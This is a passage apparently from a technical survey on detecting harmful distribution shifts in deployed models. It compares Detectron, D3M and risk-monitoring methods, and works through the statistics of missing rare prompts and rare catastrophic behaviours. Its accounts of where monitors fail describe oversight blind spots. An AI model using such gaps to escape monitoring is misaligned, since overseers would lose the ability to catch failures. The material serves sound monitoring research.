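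With m deployment inputs, each contradiction has a weight of 1/(m + 1), so contradicting the model on all of them counts for less than getting one more training label right. Detectron removes the inputs on which the first classifier contradicted the model and trains another classifier on the rest, repeating this for up to five classifiers in total. The statistic is the share of inputs on which any of these classifiers contradicted the model. To set the threshold, Detectron runs this procedure 100 times on reference inputs that the model wasn't trained on.

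Another version of Detectron compares how uncertain the classifiers are, measured by the entropy of their averaged predictions. With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, it detected the shift in 92% of runs. The best kernel test in the experiments described earlier needed 1,000 images to reach 82%. The setups differ, but a large gain is plausible because Detectron uses the training labels and the structure of the task, while the kernel test used only pixels.

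Training so many classifiers takes a lot of computation, and the team must keep the training data at hand. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids both problems. During training, the network learns a probability distribution over its output scores instead of a single set of scores. D3M then draws many sets of predictions from this distribution, measures the share of predictions in each set that differ from the model's usual answers, and records the largest share. It raises an alarm if this share is unusually high compared with held-out reference data. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025) approaches the same task with a model that generates network weights.

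The table shows detection rates with 50 deployment items. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images from different hospitals, and the heart disease data are patient records from several countries.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 83% | 96% | 82% |
| D3M | 74% | 99% | 69% |
| Domain classifier | 4% | 59% | 98% |
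| MMD with a learned kernel | 5% | 69% | 27% |

D3M ran with a 10% false-alarm rate and the other methods with 5%, which gives it some advantage in the table. Its results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on the heart disease data.

All three shifts were known to reduce accuracy, so these figures don't show whether the tests avoid raising alarms when a shift is harmless. D3M was tested for this on hospital records. A model was trained on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored in half-year periods. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. Another model was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52. When patients of other ages were added, its performance fell clearly and D3M detected the shift. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one harmless shift and one harmful one.

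These tests can also mislead because they measure disagreement between classifiers, which isn't the same as error. After a change in the tax rate, every classifier that fits the old training data may agree on the wrong answer, and the tests then miss the problem. The alternative classifiers may also disagree about unfamiliar inputs that the deployed model handles correctly. D3M's guarantees therefore depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labels, as the argument about the two worlds implies they must.

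### Tracking errors with some labels

With a few correct labels, the team can drop those assumptions. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor the model's average loss, which for right-or-wrong answers is its error rate. They use the labelled reference data to compute an upper limit on the original error rate, and the labels that arrive in deployment to compute a lower limit on the average error rate so far. The lower limit holds at all times simultaneously. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance the team chooses. A shift that raises the error rate by no more than this tolerance has only a small, fixed probability of causing a false alarm, however large its divergence.

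Suppose the team found 50 errors in 1,000 evaluation answers. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest upper limit on the evaluation error rate, 8.9% with 95% confidence. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers gives about 6.3%. If the team uses the exact limit and tolerates an increase of two percentage points, it raises an alarm only when the lower limit on the deployment error rate exceeds 8.3%.

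Because the method averages over the whole deployment, it reacts slowly to late changes. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 15% after 200 labelled answers, the average reaches 7% after another 50. If the jump comes after 10,000 answers, it takes another 2,500. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay varies inversely with the rise in average loss, so more harmful shifts trigger earlier alarms. A monitor based on divergence reacts fastest to the shifts that are easiest to detect, which may not be the most harmful.

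Labels are expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement them with the judgements of another model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i\big),$$

where $\tilde\ell$ is 1 if the judge model considers an answer wrong and $\ell$ is 1 if it really is wrong. The first sum covers N answers that only the judge has graded. The second covers n answers with correct labels and removes the judge's average bias. The estimate therefore stays unbiased even if the shift also makes the judge less reliable.

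For example, if 10% of answers are wrong, 100 human grades give a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. Suppose a judge grades another 900 answers and misgrades 4% of them, equally often in each direction. The standard error then falls to about 2.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model answering exam-style questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step. They mixed in harder questions from step 200, and the average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The original method raised an alarm at about step 530 and theirs at about step 500, so using the judge shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220. Better judges shortened it further. The default settings allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay for both methods.

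### Rare inputs

Suppose 0.1% of deployment prompts are of a new kind and the rest follow the reference distribution. The total variation distance is then at most 0.001, whether the model answers the new prompts perfectly or helps someone build a weapon. If the model receives a million prompts a day, about a thousand of them will be of the new kind.

The chance that a sample of n deployment prompts contains at least one new prompt is

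$$1-0.999^{\,n},$$

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 prompts. The team's sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none at all, and then no analysis of the sample can reveal them.

One prompt of the new kind in the deployment sample is not enough for a test to raise an alarm. Even with a perfect detector for such prompts, finding one in the deployment sample and none in a reference sample of equal size gives a p-value of ½. Finding five and none gives 1/32, which is below 5%. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least five, the team needs about 6,700 prompts in each sample. Without the detector, the team might compare the mean vectors in 4,096 dimensions, as in the earlier example. If the new prompts lie 20 units from the old mean, they move the overall mean by only 0.02, and detecting that shift takes about 1.1 million prompts in each sample.

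Measuring behaviour directly can also miss rare behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that 100,000 simulated responses have a 95% chance of including a behaviour only if its true rate is at least about 0.003%. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

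One suggestion is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct the estimated rates afterwards. If new prompts make up 0.1% of traffic, and a filter selects 1% of traffic and catches all of them, then 10% of the selected prompts are new. Reviewing 29 selected prompts at random then gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one new prompt. But a team can only build such a filter if it has some idea of what the new prompts look like.
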